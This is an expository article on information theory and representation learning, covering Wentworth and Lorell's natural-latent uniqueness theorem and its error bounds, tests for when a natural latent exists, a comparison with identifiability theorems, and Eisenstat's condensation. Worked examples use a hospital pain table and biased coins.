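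Real observables rarely meet either condition exactly, so we need a measure of how far they fall short. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average number of bits, or answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions, that someone who knows $X$ still needs in order to specify $Y$. It is zero exactly when $Y$ is a function of $X$. The conditional mutual information $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is the number of bits that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still provide about each other once we know $\Lambda$. For two observables, the errors that Wentworth and Lorell use are

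$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} = I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{red}} = \max_j H(\Lambda' \mid X_j)$$

Under these definitions, a natural latent must be a function of the observables, at least approximately. A looser definition also allows latents that have their own noise, and a 2026 theorem relates these noisy latents to deterministic ones.

### Any mediator determines any redund

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over the same observables, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. When both conditions hold exactly, the proof takes four steps:

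1. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator. Given this value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
2. Functions of independent variables are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are also independent given $\lambda$.
3. Both of these functions equal $\Lambda'$. Let $q$ be the probability, given $\lambda$, that $\Lambda'$ has some value $v$. The probability that both functions equal $v$ is $q$, because they always agree, but it is also $q \times q$, because they are independent.
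4. The equation $q = q^2$ holds only for 0 and 1. Given $\lambda$, one value of $\Lambda'$ is therefore certain and the others are impossible, so $\lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

The proof uses only two observables, so it still works if there are more.

For the approximate case we can start from an inequality that Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Conditionally independent random variables*, describe as well known. For any three variables,

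$$H(\Lambda') \le H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2)$$

To derive it, we split the entropy of $\Lambda'$ into the part that $X_1$ leaves open and the part that $X_1$ settles, so $H(\Lambda') = H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda'; X_1)$. The information that $\Lambda'$ gives about $X_1$ can't exceed the information that $\Lambda'$ and $X_2$ give together:

$$I(\Lambda'; X_1) \le I(X_1; X_2) + I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid X_2) \le I(X_1; X_2) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$$

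The same inequality holds if we condition every term on $\Lambda$. Knowing $\Lambda$ as well as an observable can only reduce the entropy of $\Lambda'$, so we can drop $\Lambda$ from the two redundancy terms without making the right-hand side smaller:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

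So a mediator determines a redund to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If all the errors are zero, this bound reduces to the exact theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams, using their Dangly Bit Lemma. If $X$ determines $Y$ to within $\epsilon$ bits, the lemma lets us attach a copy of $Y$ to $X in any diagram of dependencies that includes $X$, adding at most $\epsilon$ bits of error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a short version of the proof. It starts from the mediation diagram $X_1 \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow X_2$, attaches a copy of $\Lambda'$ to each end, and then removes $X_1$ and $X_2$. This leaves $\Lambda' \leftarrow \Lambda \rightarrow \Lambda'$, in which the two copies of $\Lambda'$ are independent given $\Lambda$. Since the copies are always equal, $\Lambda$ must determine them.

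### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Three corollaries follow for a natural latent $\Lambda$:

- Every other mediator determines $\Lambda$, because $\Lambda$ is a redund. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator.
- $\Lambda$ determines every other redund, because $\Lambda$ is a mediator. A natural latent is therefore also the largest redund.
- If $\Lambda^*$ is another natural latent over the same observables, each of the two determines the other, so they are informationally isomorphic.

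"Smallest" and "largest" refer to what we can learn about one variable from another. In the table, we can work out the pain level from the face, and whether the patient is in any pain from the pain level. The natural latent carries more information than the redund and less than the mediator.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had ranked variables in this way by 1953. *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction* (Delsol, Rioul and colleagues, 2023) explains that his 1948 theory measures the quantity of information, which can be the same for two unrelated variables. He later proposed a definition of the information itself, which treats all variables that determine one another as a single piece of information. Delsol and colleagues prove that two variables with finitely many values determine each other exactly when a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the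 other, ignoring values with probability zero.

The isomorphism also has an approximate form. Applying the bound in each direction gives

$$H(\Lambda^* \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}}(\Lambda) + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}(\Lambda^*), \qquad H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda^*) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}}(\Lambda^*) + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}(\Lambda)$$

### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell developed these results to find out when one agent can be sure of expressing its concepts in another agent's terms. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models assign the same probabilities to the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, but their latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$, may be quite different. In each model, the latent is a mediator between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants a guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whichever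 mediator Bob uses.

Alice has this guarantee if her latent is natural. $\Lambda^A$ is then a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$. Since the agents agree about the observables, we can compute it inside Bob's model, where Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is a redund. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent. Once we know $X_1$, it is constant and so independent of $X_2$, which meets the mediation condition. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to compute* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) uses the same reasoning to show that each of two observables always mediates between them. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have chosen $X_2$, so Alice's latent must also be a function of $X_2$. It is therefore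 a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

This converse requires Alice's latent to be a mediator. Suppose her latent records only that the patient is in hospital, which is true of everyone in the table. A constant is a function of any variable, so Bob's latent always determines it, but it doesn't explain why faces and pulses go together. In fact, Bob's latent determines every redund. For example, whether a patient is in any pain is a function of every mediator Bob could use, but it isn't a natural latent.

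In the hospital, Alice could be a nurse who cares about pain and Bob could be the assistant. If pain is a natural latent over faces and pulses, and the assistant's latents fully account for the dependence between faces and pulses, then the assistant's latents determine the patient's pain. But the nurse may not be able to recover everything in the assistant's model. For example, if the assistant's latent is the face, she can't work out from her three levels of pain whether a patient is smiling.

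The theorem also doesn't identify the function that converts the assistant's latents into pain. Pain could be a complicated combination of thousands of numbers inside the assistant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar gap in communication, where the equivalence of natural latents makes translation possible in principle, but the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

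### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell use a biased coin to show how large the errors are in a simple case. Carol considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for the coin's bias $\Lambda$, its probability of landing heads. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches of flips are the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$. They are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator with no error. Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, but the second determines it only approximately, because the two batches may have different medians when the coin is nearly fair.

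To find the redundancy error, let $n = 1{,}000$ and let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of heads in the two batches. Under Carol's assumptions, every value of $N_2$ from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and

$$P(N_1 \mid N_2) = \frac{n+1}{2n+1} \cdot \frac{\binom{n}{N_1}\binom{n}{N_2}}{\binom{2n}{N_1 + N_2}}$$

Adding up these probabilities over all $N_1$ below 500 gives the chance that the first batch has a median of tails, given the second batch. We then calculate the entropy of the median for each $N_2$ and average over the 1,001 values, which gives 0.058 bits.

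A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, so the median is significantly uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Carol assigns a probability of 0.06 to that range, and the uncertainty there is roughly 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within

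$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Doubling the redundancy error makes the bound looser than necessary here, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. If we keep the two redundancy terms separate, the bound falls to $0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058$ bits. The true value of $H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda)$ is about 0.04 bits by a normal approximation, so the bound is fairly close.

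The median is a good redund but a poor mediator, so it isn't a natural latent. If both batches have a median of heads, the number of heads in the first still helps us guess whether the second has about 600 or about 900. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent if we round it to a suitable precision, because both batches will then usually give the same rounded value.

The rounding matters because mediation fails if we use the exact proportion of heads in all 2,000 flips. Once we know that proportion, we can work out the exact number of heads in one batch from the number in the other, so the batches are far from independent. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about the average frequencies of die rolls, and warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from such small differences.

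### When a natural latent exists

Uniqueness helps only if a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. A deterministic constraint is a pair of functions that always agree, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. In the hospital table, for example, the pain level we read off the face always equals the level we read off the pulse.

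Information theorists had already studied these conditions. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner asked how much shared information can be extracted separately from each of two correlated sources. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves their answer, which is that none can be extracted unless the rows and columns of the sources' joint probability table split into separate blocks, with only zeros outside the blocks. The shared part accounts for all the dependence between the sources only if they are also independent within every block.

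This gives a practical test for two observables with finitely many values:

1. Draw a dot for every value of $X_1$ and every value of $X_2$, and join two dots if the values ever occur together.
2. Find the connected groups of dots and number them. Any variable that we can compute from each observable alone must have the same value at both ends of every join, so it must be constant within a group. The group number is therefore the largest redund.
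3. Check that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent within each group. In practice, wherever two rows and two columns of a block cross, the four entries $\alpha, \beta$ (upper row) and $\gamma, \delta$ (lower row) must satisfy $\alpha\delta = \beta\gamma$.

If the check succeeds, the group number is a natural latent. If it fails, no exact natural latent exists, because any such latent would have to be isomorphic to the largest redund. Delsol and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the groups, whose running time grows with the square of the combined number of rows and columns.

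The hospital table passes because the only one of its three blocks with two rows and two columns satisfies $10 \times 15 = 10 \times 15$. Most tables fail. Suppose that of every 100 patients given two tests for an infection, 45 are positive on both, 45 are negative on both, and 5 fall in each of the mixed cells. Every combination of results occurs, so there is only one block, but $45 \times 45 \neq 5 \times 5$. The only redund is a constant, which can't explain why the tests usually agree. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell note that if no combination of values has probability zero, a natural latent exists only when the observables are independent, and then it is trivial.

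A table that passes may fail after a small change. Suppose one of the five patients in tears has a pulse of 80 instead of 110. This joins the blocks for moderate and severe pain. The mutual information between face and pulse falls only from 1.49 to 1.45 bits, but the largest redund now distinguishes only between pain and no pain, which is exactly 1 bit. It no longer accounts for all the dependence, so there is no exact natural latent. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (Banerjee, 2015) describes a distribution in which the shared information drops from 1 bit to 0 as soon as some previously impossible combinations have any probability. The interesting natural latents in practice are therefore usually approximate, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

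Two variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ that take finitely many values have a largest redund even when they have no natural latent. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) describes this redund as unique up to relabelling. But without a natural latent, no mediator is a function of every other mediator. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are themselves mediators, so such a mediator would be a function of each of them, which would make it a natural latent.

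We could instead look for the mediator with the lowest entropy, but Bruno and Vaccaro prove that finding this minimum is NP-hard. No algorithm can find it efficiently for every table unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is easy when an exact natural latent exists, because every other mediator determines that latent and so has at least as much entropy. Other theories, such as condensation, select latents by different criteria. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) motivates that theory through data compression.

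### What the isomorphism keeps and what it drops

A variable's partition divides the possible states of the world into groups in which the variable has the same value. Two variables that determine each other have the same partition, apart from states with probability zero. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) shows that, for discrete variables, equivalence classes of variables that determine each other are essentially the same as partitions, and that Shannon's measures of information depend only on the class.

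The isomorphism therefore preserves which patients count as alike, how probable each group is, and how much information the latent carries about any other variable. It doesn't preserve the features in the table below. In the first four rows, the values stand for no pain, moderate pain and severe pain. The last row uses the pain score $p$ and the number of complaints $c$, both whole numbers from 0 to 10, and assumes the pair is natural over some other observables.

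| What the isomorphism drops | One natural latent | Another, isomorphic to it |
|---|---|---|
| Names | None, moderate, severe | A, B, C |
| Order | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Distance | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 100 |
| Zero point | 0, 1, 2 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Internal coordinates | $(p, c)$ | $11p + c$ |

The order can change in more ways than a reversal. In the table's example, moderate pain has the lowest number and no pain has the highest. Delsol and colleagues point out that their ranking of variables is unrelated to the order of the real numbers, and the variables need not have numerical values. Three values can be ordered in $3! = 6$ ways. A pain score from 0 to 10 has eleven values, which can be ordered in $11! = 39{,}916{,}800$ ways.

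The last row of the table shows that even the number of coordinates can change. The code $11p + c$ turns the stoical patient at $(8, 0)$ into 88 and the anxious patient at $(2, 6)$ into 28. Dividing the code by 11 gives the pain as the whole part and the number of complaints as the remainder, so the code and the pair are isomorphic. But an assistant that could act only on the code would have no separate number for pain, and adding 1 to the code usually means one more complaint.

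Two agents can recover some of what the isomorphism leaves out by comparing their latents with the observables. If the nurse calls some patients "severe" and the assistant's model labels the same patients 0, both can see that these are the patients with a pulse of 110, so they can match "severe" to 0. But the match doesn't show that a pulse of 110 is worse than a pulse of 60, or how much worse, because neither mediation nor redundancy involves an order or a scale.

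### Changing the observables or the distribution

The isomorphism holds only between natural latents over the same observables. Suppose the assistant's two observations come from pulse sensors on the patient's wrist and fingertip, which always give the same reading. The pulse is then an exact natural latent, because either reading determines it and it determines both readings. Pain is also a natural latent, but over different observables, and the two are not isomorphic because the pulse has five values and pain has three. Someone who wanted the assistant to find pain would have chosen the wrong sensors, even though every condition of the theorem holds.

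How we group the data also matters. Wentworth and Lorell note that there is no good natural latent when $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip reveals very little about it. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead batches of 1,000 flips, either batch is enough to estimate the bias closely. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each, because their general error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. Their translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide the data into observables.

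Adding an observable can destroy a natural latent. Suppose the assistant also counts complaints, and some patients in severe pain are as silent as those in no pain. A natural latent over all three observables would also be natural over the face and the pulse, so it would have to be isomorphic to pain. But the number of complaints doesn't determine whether a silent patient is in pain, so there is no exact natural latent over all three.

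The natural latent can change with the distribution even when the observables stay the same. On a ward that never admits patients in severe pain, the hospital table loses its last two rows and the column for a pulse of 110, so the natural latent has two values instead of three. An assistant that learned its model on that ward and a nurse who had worked with all 100 patients would each have an exact natural latent. But their models have different distributions of faces and pulses, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either latent determines the other.

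## Applying both guarantees to the same data

We can compare the two guarantees by applying both to one ward. Suppose a patient is in pain on 30% of days and complains on 20% of days, and the two are independent, as they might be if most complaints are about the food. Let $P$ be 1 on days when the patient is in pain, let $C$ be 1 on days when the patient complains, and let each be 0 otherwise.

The care assistant has a video of each day and the nurses' notes. Both reveal without error whether the patient was in pain and whether the patient complained. The video also shows things that leave no trace in the notes, such as the light from the window, and the notes have peculiarities of their own, such as the handwriting. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ stand for these extras, which are independent of each other and of both bits. The observables are then

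$$X_1 = (P, C, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (P, C, N_2)$$

We can represent a video with three entries instead of its pixels because rewriting either observable in an invertible way changes none of the results below.

### Twenty-four relabelings

The pair $(P, C)$ is a natural latent over the video and the notes. Once we know it, only $N_1$ and $N_2$ remain uncertain, and they are independent, so the pair is a mediator. We can also read the pair off either observable, so it is a redund. It has four states:

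| | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Pain | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The uniqueness theorem implies that every other natural latent over these observables divides the days into the same four groups. But a model that stores the latent as two bits $(A, B)$ can assign the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 to those groups in $4! = 24$ ways.

In one of these assignments, $A$ is pain ($P$) and $B$ is complaints ($C$). In another, $B$ is pain and $A$ is the exclusive-or $P \oplus C$, which is 1 for patients who are in pain but don't complain and for patients who complain but aren't in pain, and 0 for everyone else. The code still loses no information, because anyone who knows $P$ and $P \oplus C$ can work out $C$.

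### Eight relabelings, then one

Now suppose the model's designer also requires $A$ and $B$ to be independent, as in ICA. If we arrange the four codes in a two-by-two table, the bits are independent exactly when the two pairs of opposite corners have equal products. There are only three ways to pair up the states:

| States in opposite corners | Products | Independent bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 with 0.06, and 0.24 with 0.14 | 0.0336 and 0.0336 | Yes |
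| 0.56 with 0.24, and 0.14 with 0.06 | 0.1344 and 0.0084 | No |
| 0.56 with 0.14, and 0.24 with 0.06 | 0.0784 and 0.0144 | No |

So the state with probability 0.06 must go opposite the state with probability 0.56. We can put the 0.56 state in any of four corners, which settles where the 0.06 state goes, and then arrange the other two states in two ways. That leaves $4 \times 2 = 8$ relabelings. Each is a choice of whether to swap the two bits, whether to flip the pain bit, and whether to flip the complaints bit. This is the discrete form of "permutation and elementwise reparametrization", since the only invertible functions of a bit are the bit itself and its flip.

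If the designer also fixes the distribution in advance, so that $A$ is 1 with probability 0.3 and $B$ with probability 0.2, only one relabeling survives. The four states have four different probabilities, so each code fits exactly one of them. But if pain and complaints each had a probability of 0.3, two states would each have a probability of 0.21, and the swap would survive as well.

In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's framework, the generator in this example can be any one-to-one function. All 24 maps are therefore allowed, and only the assumptions about the latents rule any out. Discrete observations usually cause difficulty in this framework, but they don't here because the video and the notes reveal the pair exactly. So two models that predict the same observations must agree about how often each of the four states occurs.

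### Fair bits

Independence helps only because the bits are biased. If a patient has an even chance of being in pain and, independently, an even chance of complaining, all four states have probability 0.25. All 24 relabelings of the states preserve this distribution, so they all give independent bits, and fixing the distribution in advance doesn't rule any of them out.

This is because $P$, $C$ and $P \oplus C$ are then alike. Each is a fair bit, and any two are independent and together determine the third, so nothing in the data distinguishes pain from the exclusive-or of pain and complaints. A model can use any two of the three as its coordinates, and each choice has 8 versions, which gives the 24.

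If only one bit is fair, only that bit can be replaced. Suppose that pain is fair and complaints have a probability of 0.2. The exclusive-or of the two is then fair and independent of complaints, so it can replace pain. Nothing can replace complaints, and 16 relabelings remain possible. Fair bits cause much the same problem here as Gaussian latents do in linear ICA, where Comon's theorem has to exclude them.

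Experiments can restore the distinction. Suppose pain ($P$) and complaints ($C$) start as independent fair bits. One trial raises the chance of a complaint to 0.8 without changing pain, and another lowers the chance of pain to 0.1 without changing complaints. In the first trial, $P \oplus C$ is still independent of $C$ but now depends on $P$. In the second, it is still independent of $P$ but now depends on $C$. Only the original pair is independent in both trials, so we are back to 8 relabelings.

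### Information and coordinates

"Recovering the latents" can mean finding which information the observables share or finding how information divides into coordinates. Natural-latent theory addresses the first problem, and identifiability theorems address the second. In the example, the mediation and redundancy conditions don't distinguish the pain bit from the exclusive-or. Independence doesn't separate what the observables share from the rest, so the light from the window is one more independent coordinate to someone who has only the video.

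We can therefore use the theories in sequence. We first look for the natural latent, which discards $N_1$ and $N_2$, and then require independent coordinates within it.

Some identifiability theorems also stop at the shared information. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) covers two kinds of recording that different mechanisms produce, such as images and sound. Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, extend this kind of result to any number of recordings with a method whose cost grows only in proportion to that number. In their model, a shared block $s$ and a private part $w_m$ produce each observation:

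$$x_m = f_m(s, w_m)$$

Every $f_m$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The learner recovers $h(s)$ for some invertible function $h$. This output contains all of the shared information and nothing else, but $h$ can mix the coordinates within the block in any invertible way. For our two bits, the corresponding guarantee would allow all 24 relabelings.

The training method resembles the search for a natural latent. One part of the objective rewards the learner for computing similar codes from different recordings of the same scene. If the codes match exactly, we can compute the code from either recording alone, so it is a redund. The other part keeps the entropy of the codes high, which favours the largest redund over a trivial one such as a constant. The two theories give different results if the private parts are still correlated given the shared block. The block can then still be the largest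 redund, but it isn't a mediator, so there is no exact natural latent.

Some theorems for discrete latents avoid the problem of dividing the block by treating it as a single latent. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which models the reasoning steps of language models with layers of discrete latents, includes a "No-Twins" condition that no two latents may have exactly the same parents and children. Our two bits are twins, since both affect the video and the notes and neither has a parent. A model that meets the condition has to merge them into one latent with four states. The theorem recovers such a latent up to a relabeling of its states, so all 24 relabelings would remain possible here too.

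### What each theory assumes

Identifiability theorems differ a good deal among themselves, so the table describes typical ones.

| | Identifiability theorems | Natural-latent uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A process with latents of a stated kind generated the data | Two agents give the observables the same probabilities |
| Link between latents and observations | The whole observation, without its noise, determines every latent | Each observable alone determines the latent, which accounts for all the dependence between observables |
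| Interventions | Many nonlinear results require them | None |
| Existence of the latent | Part of the assumptions | Depends on the distribution, and an exact natural latent is rare |

The case for assuming a true process is strongest when a system has to act. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to plan around the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but can ignore the colour of billboards. If its representation mixes relevant quantities with irrelevant ones, more data and computation won't necessarily separate them. Zheng and colleagues prove that a learner can isolate the block of task-relevant latents without interventions and without recovering every coordinate, provided that the latent state is a smooth invertible function of what the system observes and that the learner keeps the number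 of task-related latents small.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy are more sceptical about "true" latents. Trying to recover them requires believing that they are objectively real and that the model class contains the process that produced the data, and no amount of data can confirm all of this. Their theorem doesn't require these beliefs because it compares two fits with each other, much as natural-latent theory compares Alice's model with Bob's. They still assume that the generator is injective.

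Natural-latent theory assumes less about the generator as a whole, because only the natural latent has to be recoverable. Its theorem still holds if the assistant can't work out what caused the handwriting in the notes. But the theory assumes more about each observable, because the latent must be recoverable from any one of them. The theorem of Vo and colleagues meets this requirement by assuming that each recording has its own invertible generator.

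The best argument for relying on agreement between agents is that it can cover theories nobody has invented yet, whose latents a scientist can't list. If a concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that it carries over to any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and explains all the interactions between them, even if the two theories disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell also expect, plausibly but without proof, that many systems will settle on natural latents without being designed to, since a system that has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel benefits from storing the smallest mediator.

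The requirement that each observable determine the latent is hard to meet for many things people value. In an online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader points out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. One example is severe pain that a patient hides from both the camera and the nurse.

Identifiability theory has an advantage because it can tolerate observations that are individually unreliable. The two imperfect tests for an infection have no exact natural latent, and they don't identify the infection rate or their own error rates either. A table of two yes-or-no results has three free numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the infection rate and two error rates for each test. With three tests whose errors are independent, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns, which is enough to recover the model up to exchanging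 "infected" and "healthy", provided that every test is informative. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) proves that discrete models of this general kind need at least three observed children for each latent. So two observables can be enough for natural-latent theory if they are error-free, but identifying the model from tests with errors takes three. Even with the third test, we can recover the rates but can't be certain whether a particular patient is infected.

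The assumption about interventions is also partly a matter of degree. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) studies pairs of observations from before and after a perfect intervention on an unknown set of latents. The sets that the interventions can reach determine how finely the learner can divide the latents. If some latents can't be changed separately, the learner may recover only a coarser model that groups them together. A hospital whose only treatment changes both pain and complaints may therefore recover the two only as a block, much as if it had looked for a natural latent.

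### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable containing shared information. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) extends the idea to many latents by sorting information according to which observables it bears on.

The essay *Condensation* explains the theory by analogy to an information desk. Clerks keep information in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that clerks never fetch much more text than the answers require. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together, so even a narrow question may require unpacking everything.

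Formally, there is a latent $Y_S$ for every non-empty set $S$ of observables, although many of these latents may be constants. Each observable must be a function of the latents whose sets include it. A latent is above $Y_S$ if its set contains all of $S$ and something more, and we write $Y_{\supsetneq S}$ for all the latents above $Y_S$. The cost of a question about a set $B$ of observables is

$$\text{score}(B) = \sum_{S \cap B \neq \emptyset} H(Y_S \mid Y_{\supsetneq S}) \ \ge\ H(X_B)$$

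The sum includes every latent that serves at least one observable in $B$. The clerk always fetches the latents above $Y_S$ along with it, so we count only the information $Y_S$ adds to them. The score can't be lower than the information in the observables, $H(X_B)$. If the score equals $H(X_B)$ for every $B$, the condensation is perfect.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a case with three words. A fair coin picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The three words contain 4 bits, one for the topic and one for each word. If we store each word separately, we read 4 bits to answer a question about two words, although they contain only 3, because we read the topic twice. If we store the topic once, in a latent shared by all three words, we read exactly as many bits as the answer to each question contains.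 If we store the topic in a latent shared by only words 2 and 3, word 1 needs its own copy, and we again read the topic twice for any question about word 1 and either of the others.

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, we can compute each latent from any single observable in its set. Second, the latents form a Bayesian network with arrows from larger sets to smaller ones, so each latent depends on the others only through those above it. The first condition is redundancy again, but required of each latent only over its own observables.

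### Agreement about a latent and those above it

Suppose the hospital adds a pulse sensor that reveals pain but not complaints:

$$X_1 = (P, C, N_1), \qquad X_2 = (P, C, N_2), \qquad X_3 = (P, N_3)$$

where $N_3$ is independent noise. Pain now serves all three observables, while complaints serve only the video and the notes. The perfect condensation is therefore $Y_{123} = P$ and $Y_{12} = C$, with each noise term in the latent for its own observable. No free permutation remains, because the set attached to a latent shows which latent in another model it should match.

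Eisenstat's agreement theorem states that if $Y$ and $Y'$ are two perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every set $S$,

$$(Y_S, Y_{\supsetneq S}) \ \text{ and } \ (Y'_S, Y'_{\supsetneq S}) \ \text{ determine each other}$$

Nothing is above pain in this example, so every perfect condensation recovers the pain bit up to informational isomorphism. For complaints, the theorem guarantees only that the models agree about the pair $(P, C)$. One model could store $C$ and another $P \oplus C$. Given pain, either bit determines the other, so storing either one adds the same amount of information and gives the same score.

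If both latents have two values, condensation leaves 8 relabelings of the four states. We can flip the pain bit or not, and we can choose whether to flip the complaints bit separately for patients with and without pain. Independence also leaves 8 relabelings, but it allows us to swap the two bits, which condensation rules out, and it doesn't allow flipping the complaints bit to depend on pain. Only 4 relabelings satisfy both requirements, those that flip either bit, both or neither for all patients.

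Eisenstat's stricter simple score has the same effect on this ward. It adds up the full entropy of each latent, without subtracting what the latents above it reveal. Complaints have an entropy of 0.72 bits and the exclusive-or has 0.96 bits, so the simple score rules out the mixture. But if a complaint is as likely as not, both have exactly 1 bit of entropy, and the score cannot distinguish them.

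Without the pulse sensor, pain and complaints serve the same two observables, so condensation merges them into one latent and all 24 relabelings are possible again. More generally, if a natural latent exists over some observables, we can put it in the latent that serves all of them and leave each observable's remaining information in its own latent. No latent is above the natural latent, so the agreement theorem gives the same isomorphism as before.

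*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (Benhamza, Clausel and Tami, 2026) is the nearest counterpart in identifiability theory. In its medical example, inflammation affects both a brain scan and a blood test, while other latents affect only one kind of data. For each group of data types, the paper recovers the latents common to that group as a block, up to an invertible map. On our ward, the latents common to the video and the notes are pain and complaints, the same pair that Eisenstat's theorem recovers.

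Benhamza and colleagues also recover the latents individually, without interventions, if the causal graph is sparse enough and each type of data shares no structure with at least one other type. The ward doesn't meet the second condition, because pain affects everything the assistant observes. Benhamza and colleagues also assume a true process with an injective generator for each type of data, whereas Eisenstat compares two ways of organizing the same variables.

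### Mixing from above and mixing from causes

The agreement theorem resembles the result of Ng and colleagues, in which certain causal parents can mix into a variable's coordinate. Zheng and colleagues list results that recover latents only "up to ancestors or neighborhoods" as one of the field's two main kinds. On the ward with a pulse sensor, both theories allow pain to mix into the recovered variable for complaints, but don't allow complaints to mix into the one for pain.

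The reasons differ, though, because pain can leak in the theorem of Ng and colleagues when it causes complaints, and in condensation when it serves more observables than complaints do. Suppose we replace the pulse sensor with a microphone that records complaints but gives no sign of pain. Complaints now serve all three observables and pain serves only two, so complaints are above pain. Two perfect condensations may then differ on the pain bit, even though pain still causes complaints.

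So a hospital that relies on condensation has to choose its sensors carefully. If it uses both the pulse sensor and the microphone, pain helps describe the data from the video, the notes and the pulse sensor, while complaints help describe the data from the video, the notes and the microphone. Neither set contains the other, so the theorem recovers each bit separately, up to a flip. But this works only if pain and complaints are independent. If pain causes complaints, answering a question about both the pulse sensor and the microphone means reading some of the same information twice, so the condensation is no longer perfect. With the pulse sensor alone, this dependence is harmless, because a latent may depend on those above it.

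### When condensation falls short

Like natural latents, perfect condensations don't always exist, and *Condensation* warns that even approximate ones may not. One example is two fair coins $X_1$ and $X_2$ and their exclusive-or $X_3$. Any two of these are independent, so a latent that can be computed from each of two or more of them must be constant. We therefore have to store the three variables separately, which takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information.

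When the scores are slightly above the minimum, some information can leak between neighbouring latents. Eisenstat's approximate theorem allows for this by comparing a latent in one model with a somewhat larger collection of latents from the other. It bounds the remaining uncertainty by how much information the models store outside its proper place and how far they violate the required independences.

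Latents can be matched one to one only if their sets are clearly different. Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by one unit at each step. Two people could each summarize the walk by its position at a few chosen times, then fill in further positions between them. If they choose different times, no latent in one summary has an exact partner in the other, but a few latents from one summary may still determine each latent in the other quite closely. Eisenstat considers how widely such looser forms of agreement apply an open question.

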